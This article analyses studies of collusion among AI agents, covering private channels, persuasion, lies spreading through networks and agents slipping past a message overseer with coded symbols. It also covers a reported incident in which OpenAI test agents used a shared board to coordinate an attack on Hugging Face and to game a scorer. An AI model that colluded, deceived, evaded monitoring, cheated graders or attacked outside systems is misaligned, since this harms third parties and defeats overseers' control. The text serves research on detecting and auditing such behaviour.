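With five identical sellers and five identical buyers, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade. Agrawal and colleagues treat only the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. An average just above $90 is therefore weak evidence of collusion. The converging asking prices and the sellers' stated plans are better evidence.

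Pressure from an operator raised prices more than messages did. When the "CEO" told sellers that they would be decommissioned unless they kept healthy profit margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26. The increase doesn't necessarily mean more collusion, since the threat gives each seller a reason to hold out for a high price even without coordinating.

### A private channel inside a team

An operator might expect competing sellers to collude if they can talk. *Colosseum* examines whether agents that are supposed to work together also collude when two of them get a private channel. In one setting, each agent claims one software task from a shared list. The team scores more for completing many high-priority tasks, and loses points when agents choose tasks that don't suit their skills or claim the same task twice. The agents discuss their plans on a public channel before choosing.

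The study measures collusion in actions through regret, defined as how much more an agent could have earned by changing its one choice while the others kept theirs. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. If the two agents with a private channel have regrets of 0 and 1, and the other four average 3, the advantage is 2.5. A separate measure, overall regret, compares the team's total reward with the best it could have achieved.

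Coalition advantage can miss collusion. Suppose three tasks are worth 10, 8 and 3, and claiming a task that another agent has claimed carries a penalty of 10. If agents A and B privately agree to take the two best tasks, agent C gets 3. C couldn't earn more by switching, because it would incur the penalty, so its regret is 0. A and B also have no regret, so the coalition advantage is 0 even though they profited at C's expense.

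The study measures collusion in messages by having another language model, GPT-5.4, rate the conversations from 0 to 5. Three people rated 36 transcripts of the same kind, and the model agreed with the consensus of two of them about as well as the third did.

The researchers tested nineteen models, each with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. They either gave these two agents no new instructions or told them to maximise their combined reward.

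| Change after adding a private channel | No instruction to collude | Instructed to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The 11 models in the first cell are weak evidence of collusion. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to show a rise or a fall, 11 or more would show a rise about 32% of the time. Fifteen or more would do so about 1% of the time, so the results with instructions are unlikely to be due to chance.

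The study's significance tests also indicate that the private channel reliably changed how the agents talked, but not that it changed what they did. Without instructions to collude, coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The collusion rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

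Even the change in talk may be mostly harmless. A rating of 2 on one of the three scales means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so half a point is a small rise. In one example of a private message, sent without instructions to collude, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work, which is what an operator would want. Secrecy is a sign of strong collusion on the same scale, so a private channel might raise the rating regardless of what the agents say.

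The evidence of collusive action was stronger for one model, GPT-4.1-mini. In 50 pairs of runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers picked this model because it had shown a large rise in its first ten pairs. If the 50 pairs include those ten, as the description suggests, the estimate is probably too high.

The private channel also let two agents communicate more, and *Colosseum* acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of this extra capacity from that of secrecy. Researchers could test this by giving the same two agents an extra channel that all the other agents can read. If the two gained as much of an advantage as they did with the private channel, extra capacity would be the better explanation.

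Agents that agreed to collude didn't always manage it, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". Agents running Kimi K2, for example, made collusive plans but then passed up choices that would have benefited them, even when they could choose first. These agents gained a larger advantage from a simple instruction to maximise the coalition's reward than from instructions that encouraged deception. Across the 19 models, the rise in collusive talk did not correlate significantly with the rise in coalition advantage. Auditors could therefore raise false alarms if they read only messages, or miss failed attempts if they look only at results.

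### Control over shared resources

An agent can have a lot of influence without a special place in the communication network. In *Colosseum*'s hospital setting, each department has an agent that schedules patients, and another agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. All the agents share one public channel, but the provisioner is a hub in the interaction network because the departments depend on the supplies it moves.

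The researchers gave coalitions a private channel and one of three instructions. The table shows overall regret, where 0 is the best possible result for the whole team.

| Instruction to the coalition | Coalition includes the provisioner | Departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Help yourselves without hurting overall performance | 0.04 to 0.09 | close to normal |
| Help yourselves, whatever the effect on others | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
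| Damage the team, even at your own expense | 0.16 to 0.30 | 0.07 to 0.20 |

The figures of 0.04 to 0.09 match the results without collusion. Coalitions that included the provisioner usually gained an advantage over other agents while the team as a whole performed normally. These coalitions' own regret was only 0.02 to 0.08 under the first two instructions, while coalitions of departments that covertly tried to help themselves had regrets of 0.20 to 0.32. An operator who monitors only total performance could therefore miss collusion by the most powerful agent.

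The study sensibly recommends watching such agents more closely, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers refined the coalitions' prompts by hand over several rounds, and some of the advice in them differed between provisioners and departments. Better advice may explain part of the provisioner's success.

### How networks carry persuasion and false claims

*Colosseum* also tested whether colluders could persuade other agents to make choices that suited the coalition. The colluders presented bad options as helpful advice, claimed authority, or offered a favour and asked for one in return. Three models used each tactic on three networks: a star, where all messages pass through one agent; a complete network, where all agents can talk to each other; and a random network. The table averages the results across models and tactics. Lower coalition regret means the colluders did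 better for themselves.

| Network | Coalition regret without persuasion | Coalition regret with persuasion | Cases where persuasion helped the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 7.3 | 5.3 | 7 of 9 |
| Complete | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3 of 9 |
| Random | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3 of 9 |

Persuasion helped the coalition in 13 of the 27 combinations of model, network and tactic, and hurt it in 14. The study nevertheless concludes that persuasion generally helps colluders, because at least one of the three tactics worked in eight of the nine combinations of model and network. That test compares the best of three tactics with a single baseline, and the best of three would beat the baseline about three-quarters of the time even if persuasion had no effect.

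Persuasion helped colluders on average only in the star network. Agents there may have had fewer ways to check what they heard, but colluders also did worst there without persuasion, so they had the most room to improve. Each case had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs. Persuasion backfired most when both colluders chose the same attractive task and incurred the penalty for duplicates.

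False claims spread differently. In a meeting-scheduling task, dishonest agents running GPT-4.1-mini claimed that another agent was away all week. When they all told the same lie about one agent, on most networks belief in it rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars. When each liar named a different agent, belief often stayed low on the star and the complete network. *Colosseum* attributes this to the short distances in those networks, where agents are at most two links apart and honest agents can easily check a claim with others.

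Fewer agents believed the lies about different victims, but those lies did more damage to the schedule. A single widely believed lie removes one person from the meetings, whereas several less widely believed lies can disrupt many people's plans. An operator who measures only how many agents believe a lie could therefore underestimate the harm.

### Groups with and without a leader

A group may also work differently if one agent gives the others orders. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared groups with and without such an agent in a simulated social network and a simulated online shop. The main setup had 900 ordinary agents and 100 that the researchers had instructed to spread misinformation or help dishonest sellers.

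In the centralised version, a leader tracked the group's progress and assigned tasks to the others. In the decentralised version, each malicious agent could see which posts its partners had written or supported and decided for itself what to do. The agents could also share lessons from their past actions. The decentralised groups got more likes and reposts for misinformation and made more money from fraud.

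Ren and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of behaviour in leaderless groups. Agents with a leader tended to act alike, while independent agents tried more approaches and could copy those that worked. Removing the shared lessons reduced the harm the groups caused, which supports this explanation.

The result may depend on the task. Agents can promote a post without waiting for each other, so a leader adds little. A job with many connected steps might benefit more from a leader that assigns roles. The leader also ran on a small model (7 billion parameters, or 8 billion in a repeat of the experiment) and may have planned badly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that groups of capable agents do better without leaders.

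The study suggests that removing a leader may not stop a malicious group. Adding members also increased the group's reach, even with total activity held constant, though each extra member made less difference in larger groups. Many accounts that each act occasionally could therefore be more effective than one very active account.

### One pricing service for many competitors

Competitors can also coordinate through a hub without messaging each other. For example, several sellers might send their data to the same pricing service, which sets a price for each of them. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion if the sellers use the service to restrict competition.

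The effect on prices depends on what the service maximises. If it chooses the best price for each client separately, taking the other prices as given, prices end up at the competitive level. If it maximises its clients' combined profit, it acts like a cartel. The table applies the standard demand formula to three sellers and assumes that clients always accept the service's prices.

| Sellers using the service | Clients' price | Other sellers' price | Profit per client | Profit per other seller |
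|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.37 | – | 0.120 |
| Two | 1.54 | 1.43 | 0.145 | 0.180 |
| All three | 2.00 | – | 0.250 | – |

When two sellers use the service, the third seller, which doesn't use it, also charges customers more because it faces less competition.

None of the three clients gains by cancelling the service. Its profit would fall from 0.250 to 0.180 once the service had adjusted the other two clients' prices. But a client could gain by keeping the service and ignoring its recommendation. If it cut its price from 2.00 to about 1.62 while the others stayed at 2.00, its profit would rise to 0.374 until they responded. A service that can set prices automatically, or detect when clients ignore its advice, is therefore more useful to a cartel than one that only makes suggestions.

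The best-known case concerns RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, and that its software used this data to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement, which needed a court's approval. The settlement would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' private data when recommending rents. The company could train its models on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign features that aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

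In the three-seller example, the service could work out the monopoly price from old data if demand and costs stayed stable. A limit on data makes it harder to follow changes in the market or see who has cut prices, but it doesn't stop a service from maximising its clients' combined profit. The ban on features that align prices addresses that problem more directly.

An investigator who maps only messages between competitors would find no links in a case like this. The investigator also has to map shared suppliers and find out what data they receive and what their software is designed to maximise.

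### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can also create communication links that their operator didn't intend. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages on a shared internal system.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describes how the agents used the board. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, an average of about 58 each, though the number varied widely between agents. About 700 joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

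The board worked much like a broadcast network, because hundreds of agents could read each post. When one agent posted a result that looked useful for the attack and a second confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped other work to build on it.

The group had coordinators, but no single agent controlled it. The most prominent early coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% to about 5% as other coordinators became more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, so its influence extended beyond the agents it contacted directly. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents adopted shared terms for claiming a task or telling others to stop, but their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

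Some agents acted as recruiters, seeking out agents with little budget left and persuading them to run experiments that would help the group but could ruin their own chances of completing their tasks. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A reader's comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong points out that one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

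The board also spread a mistaken belief. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read a record of their actions to check how they had solved each task. METR believes OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check. Agents repeated the claim to newcomers, and hundreds of them worked on ways around the supposed check. A shared channel can therefore lead agents to put a lot of effort into acting on a false belief, even if none of them is lying.

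This case shows that agents can find an unintended channel, divide up work on it and persuade others to join in, without their operator telling them to collude. It can't show how much the channel increased the chance of an attack, because there was no comparable group without the channel. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and almost all of them came from a search for agents that had used the board, so they don't show what the tens of thousands of other agents did.

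Several other features of the case could have contributed, and they might have led to trouble even without a message board. About 95% of the agents ran on a single internal OpenAI model that the company describes as highly persistent. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The impossible tasks also gave many of the agents the same reason to cheat.

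The figure of over 90% covers agents that had already spent hours on the board. These agents were probably more willing than others to work with the group, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent picked at random would have a 90% chance of joining after reading one message.

The end of the attack also doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered. Activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified. But the remaining agents had also found little of use for tricking the scorer, so they may have stopped anyway.

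METR's account also has gaps. Its team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, found errors in the agents' work and expects that others remain. The investigation concentrated on July 7 to 13, while OpenAI's own report also covers what happened before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

To learn about causes, researchers would need to run the same models on the same tasks with different communication links. They could compare isolated agents with agents that can only read a board and agents that can also post on it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for access that would let researchers reproduce such behaviour in similar situations. METR couldn't run the main model from this incident because OpenAI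 had deactivated it.

### Auditing channels

*Colosseum* tested whether auditing private channels makes them less useful to colluders. A language model read the private messages between two agents instructed to collude, and posted a report on the public channel when it found them planning which tasks to take. In 40 pairs of runs with GPT-5.4-mini, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The audit probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.71 to 6.06.

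The auditor was instructed to flag any private agreement to divide tasks, whether or not it affected other agents. In ordinary use, it would also expose two agents that were just avoiding duplicate work. Publishing such a plan may do little harm in a cooperative team, or even help, but among companies an audit like this could reveal legitimate business secrets.

Agents may also learn to hide their meaning. Agrawal and colleagues told sellers that an overseer was reading their messages. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, all sellers were limited to five-character messages for the rest of the session. Some then sent symbols such as "~" or "↓", which the others could read as suggestions to hold or lower prices. The average trade price was still lower with oversight, at $86.24 compared with $90.52 without it, and the intervals around the two averages don't overlap. The experiment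 doesn't separate the effects of the warning, the monitoring and the shorter messages.

Oversight had almost no effect on prices when sellers also received the threatening message from their CEO. Prices averaged $96.16 with oversight and the threat, and $96.26 with the threat alone. Auditing messages can't do much about high prices that come from each seller's own instructions, so operators' prompts need checking too.

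Ren and colleagues tried instead to detect malicious agents from their behaviour. Their detector's accuracy fell from about 95% to 91% as the surviving agents learned to act more like ordinary users. Accuracy is a poor guide here because 900 of the original 1,000 agents were harmless, so a detector that never flagged anyone would have started at 90%. The share of malicious agents caught is more informative, and it also declined over time.

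*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests adapting tools that authorities use against human cartels. One is leniency, where the first member to confess avoids punishment. In a European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. A platform could similarly spare the first agent that hands over evidence of collusion.

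This might make colluders distrust each other, but only if the agents or their operators care about the punishment. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent can escape punishment by being copied or modified, much as a cheater can escape a bad record by opening a new account. Penalties for the operator would be harder to escape. A platform would also have to verify confessions, since a seller could fake evidence against a rival.

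Limits on messages can apply to public channels too. In a case described by Idowu and colleagues, container shipping companies announced future price increases that they weren't committed to, and the European Commission made them stop because the announcements could help them coordinate. A platform could let sellers publish current prices but forbid their agents from announcing prices they might charge next week.

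### Verifying claims

Reading messages doesn't reveal whether they are true. In another *Colosseum* experiment, the researchers gave every agent a reliable record of when the target of a false claim was available. Agents accepted the false claim in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none of 40 with it. The dishonest agents sent about as many false messages with the record as without it.

This is a favourable test, because the record directly contradicted the lie and appeared in every agent's prompt. Agents that have to look up a record may not do so. Many claims, such as a seller's promise to keep its price high next week, also have no record to check. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had no reliable way to learn how the scorer worked. Giving them that information could have corrected their mistake, but it would also have helped them cheat.

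The same trade-off arises in markets. A verified record of every seller's sales would expose a seller that lied about running out of stock. But it would also let a cartel check whether its members were keeping to their agreed shares, as the lysine producers did with their trade association's monthly figures. A platform can reduce this risk by confirming only what an agent needs to know, such as whether an item is in stock, without revealing each seller's sales.
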